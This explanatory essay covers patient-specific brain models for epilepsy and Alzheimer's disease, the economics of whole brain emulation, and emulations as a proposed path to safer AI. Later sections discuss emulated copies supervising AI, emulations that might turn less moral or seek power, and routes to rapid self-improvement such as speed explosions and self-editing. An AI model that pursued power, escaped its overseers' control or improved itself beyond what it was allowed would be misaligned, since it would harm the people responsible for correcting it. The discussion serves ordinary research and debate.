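About 30 percent of people with epilepsy still have seizures despite medication. For some of them, surgeons can remove the tissue where the seizures start, called the epileptogenic zone. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts long-term success at 60 to 80 percent when seizures start in the temporal lobe and 40 to 60 percent when they start elsewhere. Surgery often fails because the zone is hard to find. No test measures it directly, so doctors infer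 its location from scans and, in difficult cases, from electrodes placed in the brain for days or weeks to record seizures.

The virtual epileptic patient, developed in Marseille, is software that helps with this search. The team builds a model for each patient as follows:

1. One MRI scan shows the brain's shape, which software divides into 162 regions. A second type of MRI estimates how strongly the regions are connected.
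2. Each region gets a set of equations called the Epileptor, which describes how a seizure starts, spreads and stops without representing any neurons.
3. Software adjusts each region's excitability until the simulated seizures resemble those that the electrodes recorded. It produces a range of likely values for each region.
4. The model flags regions whose excitability exceeds a threshold as part of the epileptogenic zone. Doctors can then delete regions from the model to see whether the seizures stop.

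The team first tested the method on the records of 53 patients whom doctors had already evaluated. About 60 percent of the regions the model flagged were in the zone the doctors had identified, and most of the others were close to it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the doctors and the model used the same electrode recordings, and the doctors may have been wrong.

The outcomes of surgery provide a better test. Of the 53 patients, 25 had an operation. Surgeons had left behind an average of 2.8 percent of the regions the model flagged in patients whose seizures stopped, compared with 40.7 percent in those whose seizures continued. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* explains that the regions left behind in the second group may have been causing the remaining seizures. But larger operations could produce the same pattern, since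 removing more tissue leaves fewer flagged regions behind and is also more likely to remove the true source.

Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues created 30 virtual patients based on real ones (*Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, 2025). Nobody knows a real patient's epileptogenic zone for certain, but researchers choose the zone in a virtual patient, so they can check whether a method finds it. This tests the fitting procedure well, though it can't show that real seizures follow the model's equations.

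### The EPINOV trial

A randomised trial called EPINOV, which began in June 2019, is testing whether the virtual epileptic patient model improves epilepsy surgery. It plans to include 356 patients aged 12 to 65 from 11 French epilepsy centres, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*. All patients have the usual evaluation, but doctors see the model's results for only one group. The main measure, according to trials.co, is the share of patients who are free of seizures and disabling side effects after a year.

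Only a fairly large benefit would show up clearly. If the two groups are equal in size and the control group has a 50% success rate, the other group's rate would have to be about 10 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. The doctors also know which group each patient is in, which could influence other decisions about the patient's care.

In *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end by late 2026, with data analysis to follow. At a 2025 meeting, the team presented two cases. In one, the model indicated that surgeons could have stopped the seizures by removing less tissue. That finding would be valuable if correct, but nobody can repeat the operation to check. A company is preparing a commercial version of the model, which will need further testing before hospitals can use it.

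Zhao and colleagues describe the virtual epileptic patient as "largely investigational" and point out that finding the zone more precisely doesn't necessarily stop more seizures. For example, a model might correctly locate the zone in an area the patient needs for speech, where surgeons can't safely operate.

More detail does not always help either. *High-resolution Bayesian Virtual Epileptic Patient using neural field models* describes a version with 327,684 points on the brain's surface instead of 162 regions. The software could build it for only 12 of the 25 patients who had surgery. It failed for the others mainly because their brains had damaged tissue or their scans wouldn't align. Damaged tissue is common in people who need this operation, so a clinical tool would have to handle it.

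### Choosing where to stimulate

Doctors can also treat some brain diseases with electric currents, and a model can help them choose where to apply the current and how strong it should be. The EU-funded Neurotwin project tried this for Alzheimer's disease. It used each patient's scans to calculate how current would flow through their head, and a model of their brain activity to predict the response. CORDIS's *Digital twins of the brain to improve treatment outcomes* describes a pilot trial in which 30 patients received 40 daily sessions at home over eight weeks. The current alternated 40 times a second to strengthen gamma waves, fast brain rhythms that are often weaker in Alzheimer's disease. The trial also included periods of sham treatment for comparison. The project's coordinator reports effects on gamma activity but gives no results for memory or thinking.

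Another randomised trial reports better outcomes from a simpler approach. In *Home-Based Gamma Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation in Patients With Alzheimer Disease*, patients' general mental abilities, daily functioning and memory for associations improved with stimulation of the precuneus, a region near the top and back of the brain. According to *The Visual System in Alzheimer’s Disease*, the trial had 50 patients and found no change in blood markers of the disease, and researchers have not yet established a lasting benefit.

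Both trials compared real stimulation with sham stimulation, so neither can show whether a personal model improves treatment. To test that, a trial would give everyone real stimulation and use the model to choose the target for only half of them.

A model made from scans may also lack information that affects how a patient responds to treatment. *Neuromodulatory interventions for Alzheimer’s disease* describes an experiment in which a single session of stimulation helped memory most in patients without the gene variant APOE ε4, less in those with one copy, and least in those with two. Researchers could add a patient's genes to a model, but they would first need enough data to know what effect those genes should have.

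In epilepsy, the Marseille team hopes that stimulation could eventually help doctors find the epileptogenic zone, where seizures start, without putting electrodes in the brain. In *Virtual brain twins for stimulation in epilepsy*, Wang, Dollomaja and colleagues (2025) modelled the brain of a 23-year-old woman whose seizures had almost stopped after surgery. They simulated applying two currents to her scalp, at 1,000 and 1,005 cycles per second. Neurons barely respond to such fast currents, but where the two overlap, their combined strength rises and falls five times a second, which can affect deep tissue.

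The simulated current triggered a simulated seizure, and the fitting software correctly traced it to the region where the model's seizures begin. But all the stimulation data came from the model, so the test doesn't show whether the method would work on recordings from a real patient's scalp.

### Designing neural implants

An emulation could help engineers design implants that send signals into the brain. For example, an implant for blind people might stimulate the visual cortex to produce the outline of a letter. Engineers could try thousands of patterns on an emulation, which, unlike a mouse, could tell them what it sees.

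The emulation would need realistic neuron shapes, because the effect of an electric current on a neuron depends mainly on where the neuron's fibres run, and a neuron modelled as a single point has no fibres. Engineers would also want to know how the tissue changes over months, since scars often form around electrodes and weaken their signals. An emulation without glia could not predict the scarring.

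Once an implant is in a patient, speed matters more than detail. Some implants could use a model to detect an approaching seizure and stimulate the brain to stop it. *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that such a model must work within the delays and limited bandwidth of the sensors and stimulators that connect it to the brain. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that if the signals arrive late, the model may raise false alarms or miss real danger. An emulation that fills a data centre and runs at roughly real time would be a poor choice for this job. A small model of the tissue around the implant could run on a chip that the patient carries.

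### How much of a patient can doctors measure?

All these patient-specific models are limited by the measurements used to build them. In 2026 a review led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick, *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*, proposed judging digital twins on a "measurement-defined emulation scale". As the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* explains, the scale depends less on the number of simulated neurons than on three properties of the measurements: how fine they are, how much of the brain they cover, and whether researchers can update them as the brain changes.

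The Fudan University model, for example, has as many neurons as a human brain, but its data on an individual patient come from MRI scans, in which each cubic millimetre covers about 140 million synapses. Simulating more neurons doesn't add information about the patient. Jianfeng Feng, who worked on both the Fudan model and the review, says that current models reproduce only selected features of a person's brain.

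The personal information in a brain scan may add little to a model of that person's brain. In an article republished by MedBound Times, researchers whose study appeared in Nature Neuroscience say that most "brain twins" match a person's brain only slightly better than the same model using a random stranger's wiring. The virtual epileptic patient may partly avoid this problem because it also uses recordings of the patient's own seizures.

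More complicated models can make the problem worse. *Towards a physics-informed multiscale digital twin for precision medicine in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) warns that its proposed model may have more unknown values than any realistic set of measurements from one patient could determine. Its developers would have to take some values from groups of patients or from laboratory experiments, and the more they did this, the less specific the model would be to that patient.

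Zhang's team suggests combining MRI of the whole brain with electron microscopy of small areas and statistical maps of cell types. For a living patient, the microscopy would require tissue that surgeons were removing anyway, or samples from other people. The resulting model would be specific to the patient at the scale of brain regions but generic at the scale of synapses.

### What a destructive scan rules out

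A personal emulation made by today's methods would do very well on the first two parts of the Warwick scale and fail the third. Its measurements would be fine enough to show synapses and would cover the whole brain, but nobody could update them. Suppose a woman with severe depression wants to know which of three drugs would help her. An emulation of her brain might give the best possible answer, but she would have to die before anyone could build it. (Some people hope that an emulation could let them survive death, which is a different purpose from treating the original.)

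Doctors couldn't avoid the problem by scanning her identical twin. Twins share nearly all their genes, but their brains develop differently and store different memories. If a twin's emulation responded well to a drug, that would be useful evidence that the drug would help her, but it wouldn't guarantee it.

Other patients could still benefit. If people with depression or Alzheimer's disease agreed to have their brain activity recorded while they were alive and to donate their brains after death, emulations of those brains might show how a treatment works and which patients it is likely to help.

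A generic emulation could also be useful without matching anyone exactly, as long as it predicted patients' responses to drugs better than mice do. Drug developers rely heavily on mice, which can't report their mood and whose brains differ from ours in many ways. An emulation could help researchers reject drugs that are unlikely to work and choose which dose to try first, though they would still need trials in people. Doctors might also adjust it using a patient's scans, genes and medical history, but it would match the patient only as closely as those data allowed.

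### When a simpler model is enough

Wang and colleagues say a brain twin should be "as simple as possible, but as complex as necessary". An epilepsy surgeon mainly needs to know where seizures start, and a model with 162 regions may locate that well enough. Adding 86 billion neurons would create billions of new unknowns, and the surgeon would learn nothing more about the patient.

For many drug questions, researchers have better options than waiting for an emulation. They can use liver cells to test whether a compound damages the liver, and human brain tissue left over from surgery to test whether it calms overactive neurons. They can also use models of small brain circuits to predict how a sedative changes brain rhythms.

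An emulation would be hard to replace for questions about how molecules affect thoughts or feelings, such as why a drug relieves one person's depression but not another's. AI trained on many patient records might predict who will respond without explaining why, which may be enough for choosing a treatment. But those records contain nothing about a drug that no patient has taken. An emulation could in principle predict that drug's effects from its chemistry, if the builders had included the right receptors and the right rules for how the brain adapts.

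## Would emulated people be useful workers, or make advanced AI safer?

An emulation of a skilled person could do useful work, but at today's prices it would cost about 200 times as much per hour as the living expert, and far more than an AI system doing the same task. Cost matters less to the argument that emulations could make AI safer, because its supporters want emulations for their human values rather than for cheap labour. But human emulations will probably arrive after the AI they are supposed to make safe.

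### What copying changes

Raising and training a lawyer takes more than twenty years, but anyone with enough hardware could duplicate an emulated lawyer by copying a few petabytes of data. Each copy could start work immediately. For most jobs the emulation would have to be able to learn, since one that couldn't would forget each client's instructions.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out how copying emulated workers would affect wages. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She keeps agreeing to new copies, which compete with one another for work, until the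 wage falls to her minimum. This would happen even if every other lawyer refused to be copied, and a large share of all contract lawyers could end up being copies of her.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson described the wage that would result:

wage = cost of running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + a margin that keeps at least two emulations competing

Training would add little to the cost of an emulation's labor if the trained emulation were copied many times. For example, if an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run and needs 2,000 hours to learn a job, its training costs $80 million. If a thousand copies then work 10,000 hours each, training adds only $8 to the $40,000 cost of each hour, so nearly all of the wage would go on hardware.

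### The Age of Em

Hanson developed this argument into a 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, which describes a world run by emulations, or "ems". Most are copies of the best few hundred humans and typically run at 1,000 times human speed, according to MIT's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. Many are "spurs", copies that exist for a few hours to do one task. The economy might double every month. Biological humans can't compete, so they all retire and live on their fast-growing investments, though anyone without investments would need other support. The whole era might last only a year or two, though a typical em would experience each year as a thousand.

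Another economist, Bryan Caplan, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He also expected employers to copy the most docile people rather than the best. Hanson disputed both points.

The scenario depends on three main premises:

1. Emulations arrive before AI reaches human level by other methods.
2. Their hardware is cheap, fast and quick to manufacture.
3. Some highly productive people agree to be copied, and governments allow it.

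AI progress has undermined the first premise. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their fields had moved towards human-level ability in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent, with no sign of acceleration, which implies that human-level AI would take two to four centuries. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he wrote that impressive new demonstrations did not change his mind, because he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive. AI has since advanced far faster than he assumed, and most forecasters now expect AGI well before a human emulation. Hanson was still presenting his scenario in 2026, in a talk called *The Age of EM*.

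He also replied to critics who thought AI would follow emulations within hours. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries of AI research at the current pace would take 20 doublings. If emulations appeared halfway through, ten doublings would remain. At one doubling a month, these would take ten months, which a fast emulation would experience as several centuries. This reply works only if AI is still centuries away. If emulations appeared when AI was five years away at the current pace, a third of a doubling would remain, and the age of em would last about ten days.

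The second premise also looks doubtful, at least for early emulations. They would run at roughly human speed rather than 1,000 times faster, and there would be few of them. The memo on the AI transition estimates that the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, the entire stock could run 2,000 emulations.

AI progress doesn't affect the third premise. Hanson's reasoning about wages also applies to any worker that employers can copy, so AI could push wages towards the cost of hardware without anyone emulating a brain.

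### What an hour of emulated work would cost

The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. It assumes that a senior professional costs about $200 an hour, 200 times less. The result depends heavily on the number of chips and the emulation's speed:

| Assumption | Chips | Cost per hour of emulated work | Compared with a $200 expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse kept | 40,000 | $80,000 | 400 times as much |
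| Memo's central estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 times as much |
| The same, at five times human speed | 20,000 | $8,000 | 40 times as much |
| Memory that Hanson assumed in 1994 | About 1,600 | About $3,100 | 16 times as much |
| Compact model that needs only 10¹⁵ operations per second | 15 | $30 | About a seventh as much |

The last row assumes that the model's memory shrinks as much as its arithmetic, to about 1.2 terabytes. Nobody knows whether a model that small could still behave like a particular person for months.

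These figures also assume that the emulation works whenever it is running. If it needed sleep and leisure to stay healthy, and worked eight hours in every 24, the central estimate would triple to $120,000 per working hour. Its owners could avoid some of this added cost by resetting it to an earlier, rested state after each task, but it would then forget the task.

At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation that needed only 100 chips would cost $200 an hour, the same as the human expert. If hardware prices halved every two years, an emulation that now needs 20,000 chips would also fall to $200 an hour in about 15 years. One that first ran in the 2070s might therefore be cheaper than a person from the start.

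Cheaper chips wouldn't make emulation competitive with AI, because AI runs on the same chips. At the memo's prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens (fragments of words), a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for 3 to 9 cents. An emulation that took three hours to write the same document would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. Even if the AI produced a hundred times as much text while thinking, the emulation would still cost over 10,000 times as much. The emulation's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needs 100 chips.

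People can often find work even when a competitor is better at everything, provided they charge little enough. This protects a human lawyer from AI because nobody can use her brain to run an AI model. An emulation lacks this protection because its owner could run AI on the same chips. The emulation would be worth running only for work that specifically needs a human mind, or one particular person.

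### The case for emulations as a route to safer AI

Emulated people might help make advanced AI safe. AI developers have to train good values into a system that starts without any, and they have no reliable way to check that they succeeded. An accurate copy of a decent person would start with that person's values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists this among the reasons Bostrom gave in 2014 for thinking emulation a safer path to AGI than the alternatives. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Eth argued in 2017 that emulation is probably the best path, especially if the people copied are unusually moral.

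Anna Salamon made a more detailed case in her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which was based on work with Carl Shulman. She expected emulated researchers to eventually build AGI themselves, so it would still need to be made safe, but they might have more time to do it carefully. Suppose one country leads the race to build AGI by four years, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. If it could run trusted researchers at 1,000 times human speed, it would have 4,000 years of research time before its rivals caught up.

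The leader could also test these researchers in a way that is impossible with living people, by starting many copies of one person from the same saved state, giving each a different temptation, and seeing which behaved badly. If the person passed, the leader could put more copies in the same role. Copies could also supervise AI systems. For example, an AI company that trusted one careful reviewer could run a hundred copies of her to review its models' work.

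Researchers could also use an emulation as a reference for what people value. They could present it with a moral dilemma and arguments about it, record its answer, then reset it to its earlier state and present the arguments in a different order. Unlike a living person, the emulation would not remember the first conversation. If the two answers agreed, researchers would have better evidence that the emulated person really held that view.

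Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting in Oxfordshire where about thirty researchers discussed whether a concerted effort on emulation could produce "aligned software intelligence" early enough to reduce the danger from other AI. According to the report, this would work only if AGI isn't extremely close, extra effort can greatly speed up emulation, and hurrying doesn't create other risks.

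### Objections to relying on copied people

Timing is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Even with help from AGI, a human emulation would take at least about a year to build. According to the memo, early work on emulation could therefore matter mainly if governments agreed to a worldwide pause in AI development that lasted long enough for someone to finish an emulation.

The memo estimates how much $100 million spent now would help in that case. It assumes that the money would save Δ = 0.3 months of the T = 12 months needed to build an emulation, and that the pause has a constant risk h of collapsing each month. The money makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during the time saved:

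probability ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, which gives 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent. If the pause is more stable, the emulation gets finished anyway, and if it is less stable, the pause collapses too early. The memo also puts the chance that such a pause happens and emulations prove useful at about 1 percent. Multiplying these gives less than one chance in 10,000 that the money matters. The inputs are guesses, but the result would have to be too low by a large factor for this to be a strong reason to spend the money.

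Cost and speed weaken Salamon's argument as well. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give 20 years of research time rather than 4,000, and at human speed it would give only four. In 2026, one percent of the world's AI chips could run about 20 emulations. For the price of running one emulation for an hour, a laboratory could hire a trusted living expert for 200 hours. Adding researchers also has diminishing returns. Hanson wrote that in some fields progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many people would make ten times as much progress.

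An imperfect copy might not have the original's values. According to the memo, errors in the copy's learning rules or chemistry might produce a person who is effectively drunk or insane. Obvious confusion would be easy to notice, but a slight loss of empathy or self-control might appear only after months, when the emulation already had important responsibilities. Builders may also use machine learning to fill gaps in their measurements. The emulation could then seem human for half a minute but gradually diverge, because the parts that learn would not work as human neurons do.

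Even a perfect copy might not remain trustworthy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes a warning from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that an emulation might behave less morally than its original because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. It would know that its body was dead and that other people could pause, copy or delete it, and it might have more influence than any human has had. Decades of good behaviour in ordinary life are weak evidence about how someone would react to this. People also vary in their values, and human nature includes aggression and a desire for power. The first volunteers would also be unusual, since they would have to accept a scan that kills them.

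Salamon's repeated tests are a partial answer, because they would reveal more about a person than any job interview. But testers can't be sure that a simulated temptation resembles a real one, and Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent such tests.

A hundred copies of one emulated reviewer would tend to overlook the same mistakes. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might be better at solving problems that require worldwide cooperation, but they could also impose their values on everyone else. Whoever controlled the hardware could misuse the copies, for example by resetting any that began to disagree.

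Using an emulation only as a reference for human values would require far fewer copies and avoid most of these dangers, because the emulation wouldn't need to be given any power. But one person's values don't represent everyone's, and researchers can already survey living people and study AI models trained on huge amounts of human writing. An emulation would add the ability to repeat a conversation from the same starting point. This would be most useful for studying slow changes, such as what someone would believe after years of reflection, but emulations are also hardest to validate for those questions.

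### Does emulation research speed up AI?

Some critics think research on emulation is harmful even if a finished emulation would be good. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody can emulate a whole brain without first learning to emulate parts of it, such as a single neuron's behaviour or the way a region learns.
2. AI developers could use some of these partial results to make AI more capable.
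3. An emulation is safe only if nearly every part is right, including the parts responsible for empathy and judgement.
4. A research programme is therefore much more likely to help AI developers than to finish a trustworthy emulation.

Secrecy probably wouldn't prevent this, because such a large project would need many people, who would take their knowledge elsewhere. Some critics consider research into how neurons learn riskier than wiring maps, but builders couldn't simply avoid that research, because an emulation can't do useful work without the learning rules.

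Companies are already looking to the brain for ideas. Flourish, a startup that develops brain-inspired AI, raised $500 million in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). It hopes to build models that use much less power than today's. At Eon Systems, which made the virtual fly, Andregg promises uploads that share their owners' values, but he also lists discovering the brain's "intelligence algorithms" as a goal. Salamon raised the concern that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all help brain-like AI as well as emulation. According to Foresight Institute, people had raised this concern before the 2023 workshop without reaching a consensus.

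The memo estimates that the effect is tiny. It lists 20 major advances in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the original idea of neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images. From this and from research budgets, it guesses that neuroscience now accounts for about 3 percent of AI progress. A $100 million investment would be about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

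3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The memo estimates that the whole $100 million investment would bring AGI forward by about a day, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The number of years before AGI doesn't affect this estimate, because a fixed $100 million is a smaller share of total spending over a longer period. If the investment instead stayed at the same share of funding throughout that period, AGI would arrive about a day sooner for each year that remained.

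The memo's estimate assumes less success than the critics worry about. It extrapolates from a period when neuroscientists understood little about how brains learn, and from an investment too small to change that. If a much larger programme discovered the learning rules of the human cortex, neuroscience's past influence on AI would be a poor guide to how useful those rules would be. The memo allows for a 20 percent chance per decade of a breakthrough that brings AI forward by five years, which would speed up progress by about 10 percent on average. A programme that did most of the world's relevant neuroscience would account for most of that gain, or about a month per year.

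Current spending on emulation is far below that level, so the memo's estimate of a small effect is more relevant. The critics' argument would be stronger for a programme large enough to emulate a human, because AI companies could use its partial results years before anyone could run the emulation.

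## Could an emulation improve itself faster than its original?

An emulation would not automatically improve itself faster than its original, the person whose brain it copies. At first, it would know no more than she does about how to make a brain more intelligent. It could later improve faster than she does if it ran faster than a living brain, or if someone used spare copies to test changes that nobody would risk on a living person. But both would take hardware, money and research that the emulation itself doesn't provide, and outside researchers with the same files could run the same tests.

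### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might rapidly improve themselves is usually traced to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, which could then design one better still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

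The philosopher David Chalmers laid the argument out in more detail, as Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. Leaving out his qualifications about timing and disasters, it has three steps:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If so, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

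Chalmers uses emulation to support the first step. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would count as human-level AI. Good's reasoning supports the third step, because it begins with a machine that is already better than people at designing machines. An emulation of an ordinary person would not be better at this, so it needs something else to get past the second step.

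### Why a copy starts with no advantage

The argument against applying Good's reasoning to emulations is short:

1. A faithful copy has its original's abilities and no more.
2. The original does not know how to redesign her own brain to make it more intelligent.
3. Running on a computer adds no knowledge of how that brain works.
4. Therefore the copy, when it starts, does not know how to redesign its brain either.

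The premise that an emulation has the same abilities as its original follows from what an emulation is. If a copy of a mediocre chess player started winning tournaments, its builders would suspect an error in the scan. Both the copy and the original could use a chess program.

The premise about redesign is true of everyone alive. A leading neuroscientist can explain how her neurons fire, but she can't say which of her synapses to change to become a better neuroscientist. Even if she knew, she would have no way to change them. Becoming software would remove only the second obstacle, so the premise has to be about knowledge rather than access.

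Running on a computer would not by itself teach an emulation how its mind works, just as having a liver doesn't teach people how livers work. Builders can copy a brain without knowing how the whole works. Hanson compares this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine without having to understand it.

This premise could be misleading if building an emulation required a deep theory of the brain. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists whether it would as an open question. If it did, people might know a good deal about improving brains by the time the emulation existed. But they would have learned it from the research, and the original and her copy could read the same papers.

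Good's argument also assumes that each machine is designed. If people can design a machine, a better designer can presumably design a better one. But nobody designed the human brain. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* says that people who built an emulation would in effect be "stealing" the technology. Copying a brain is no evidence that the copiers, or the copy, could design one.

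### Emulation is not an extendible method

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the first human-level AI will be made. He defines an extendible method as a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He notes that human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent.

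He says that emulating brains better also stops producing more intelligent systems "beyond a certain point". Suppose a woman can solve 80 of the 100 problems in a test. An early, inaccurate emulation of her might solve 50. Better scans and neuron models might raise that to 65 and then 78, but even a perfect emulation would solve only 80. Scanning someone who can solve 95 would raise the limit to 95.

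Chalmers had already made this point in a 2009 talk, according to The New Atlantis. He says only that emulation is "not obviously extendible", which leaves open whether someone could extend it with enough work.

### Running faster

Speed is the simplest advantage an emulation might have. Chalmers treats it as separate from intelligence, since a mind that has the same thoughts in half the time is not more intelligent. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running 10 percent faster gains more than an extra month every year. An emulation running at five times human speed would improve itself faster than its original in the ordinary sense of learning more in the same period. It could finish a four-year degree in under ten months, if its teachers could keep up.

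Speed helps less with research, because researchers also have to wait for results. Suppose half of a project is thinking and half is waiting for experiments. If the emulation thinks five times as fast, the project takes

50% + (50% ÷ 5) = 60%

of the original time. Even infinitely fast thinking could not reduce it below 50 percent. If the project were 90 percent thinking, the same speed-up would cut it to 28 percent.

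A slow emulation would be at a severe disadvantage. The largest human-scale brain simulation so far ran at about 1/120 of real time in its slowest test. At that speed, the project would take

50% + (50% × 120) = 6,050%

of the original time, or about 60 times as long. A researcher who would have finished in a year would need 60 years. The first emulations will probably run at somewhere near human speed, so their advantage could be small or negative.

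The calculation assumes that the experiments are physical, for example on brain tissue or new chips. Experiments on emulated brains would speed up along with the emulation. At five times human speed, researchers could check in 73 days whether an edit stays harmless for a year of experience. Research on improving emulations might therefore benefit from speed more than most science, but people would still need to compare some results with living brains.

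A fast emulation might design faster computers for itself and so keep accelerating. Chalmers traces this idea, the "speed explosion", to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose researchers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. If they run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Sotala notes that the time needed to build the computers could prevent this. If one of the two years is building work that can't be sped up, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year. The new computers would also have to run a single brain faster, which is harder than running more brains at once.

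Living researchers would not gain this speed advantage, because access to an emulation's code doesn't make them think faster. But any AI that runs on computers could also be sped up, and a faster emulation would still have to work out how to improve its brain.

### Copies working in parallel

Copying an emulation would provide more workers, but the gain depends on how much of the work they can divide. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction f of a task can be shared among n workers, they finish it faster by a factor of

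1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

With 100 copies, a project that is 90 percent divisible goes about nine times faster. One that is 50 percent divisible goes less than twice as fast. (The copies could instead use the extra labour to attempt a larger project in the same time.)

Copies of an emulation would share the original's blind spots, whereas outside researchers could hire a hundred different people for far less money. Copying would help most if the original had a rare skill that others could not learn quickly.

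Sotala also suggests that digital minds could share skills, so that only one of them would have to learn each skill. That would be a large advantage, but it works only if skills can be separated from the rest of the mind. If a woman's knowledge of French is spread across billions of synapses that also store other things, nobody could paste it into an emulation of someone else. Two copies of the same woman would be easier to combine, but they would still diverge as they had different experiences.

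### Backups and better teaching

Shulman suggests saving an emulation regularly, finding the state in which it works best, and starting a fresh copy from that state for every short task. He thinks this might multiply the emulation's output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, but he compares the gain to a "one-time flat multiplier". Once every task gets a fresh copy, repeating the method brings no further improvement, whereas an intelligence explosion needs gains that make the next gain easier to achieve.

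Shulman's proposal for education comes closer to self-improvement. Thousands or millions of copies could study the same subject by different methods. Researchers would then copy the most successful for the next round and delete the rest. Learning could accumulate this way without anyone understanding the brain.

An emulation could still learn only as much as a human brain can. Hanson speculates that after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn. Shulman expects some teaching methods developed on one person's emulations to suit only that person, but others should work on unrelated emulations, and perhaps on living students too.

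Backups would also make experiments safer, since a bad change could be undone. But the emulation may be a poor judge of when to undo it. Sotala gives the example of an upload that deals with the stress of its friends' deaths by creating a delusion that they are alive, and afterwards might not want to remove it. Someone whose mind has not changed would need to keep the backup and have the power to restore it.

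### Editing a brain directly

An emulation's synapses are numbers in a file, so anyone with access to the file could change them, but it is hard to know what to change. A human emulation has about 170 trillion synapses, and inspecting them all at one per second would take it over five million years. Software could search much faster, but only if someone could specify what to look for.

Sotala says a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes make sense. Programmers could build an AI to be easy to understand, and it might read its own design documents. If it used a standard algorithm and found a paper describing a better one, it could switch. To show how much better algorithms can help, Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better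 algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

A brain has no labelled routine that an emulation could replace in this way. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compares the brain to decades-old financial software that is tangled and available only as machine instructions, without readable source code. Rafal Smigrodzki replied on a mailing list that such analogies are tricky because emulations won't be much like today's software. That is fair, but the comparison requires only that both can be very hard to redesign when nobody can explain how they work.

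Some edits would need less understanding. Sotala and Shulman both suggest altering an emulation to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. An editor might also be able to remove the neural effects of tiredness. If so, an emulation could go from working eight hours a day to working 24, a threefold gain that could not be repeated.

Larger improvements would require new brain structures. Brain size correlates somewhat with intelligence, both among people and across species, so adding neurons might help, but someone would have to decide where to connect them. Sotala discusses a more ambitious idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" that would perceive the structure of computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. A mind with one might become much better at designing further additions, which could start a chain of improvements. However, nobody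 knows how to build such a region or attach it to a human brain.

Opinions differ on how far editing could go. Shulman describes Bostrom's scenario in which an emulation finds ways to enhance its own intelligence, then uses the gains to find more. Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* that brains will remain too poorly understood for this. In his summary of the book, he allows only "a limited set of tweaks", though he imagines a thousand useful ones. In his 1994 essay, he expected people to modify uploads substantially only after learning much more about the brain's large-scale organisation, and he thought the era of uploads would then be over.

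The disagreement is about how quickly someone will make the necessary discoveries. Bostrom's scenario begins with a discovery, which an emulation wouldn't know just by being an emulation. Nor would it have better access to its code than outside researchers would. It could feel the effects of an edit, which might be valuable, but it could also describe them to the researchers. The researchers would have an advantage too, because an edit to the emulation's brain wouldn't affect their judgement.

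### Trial and error without understanding

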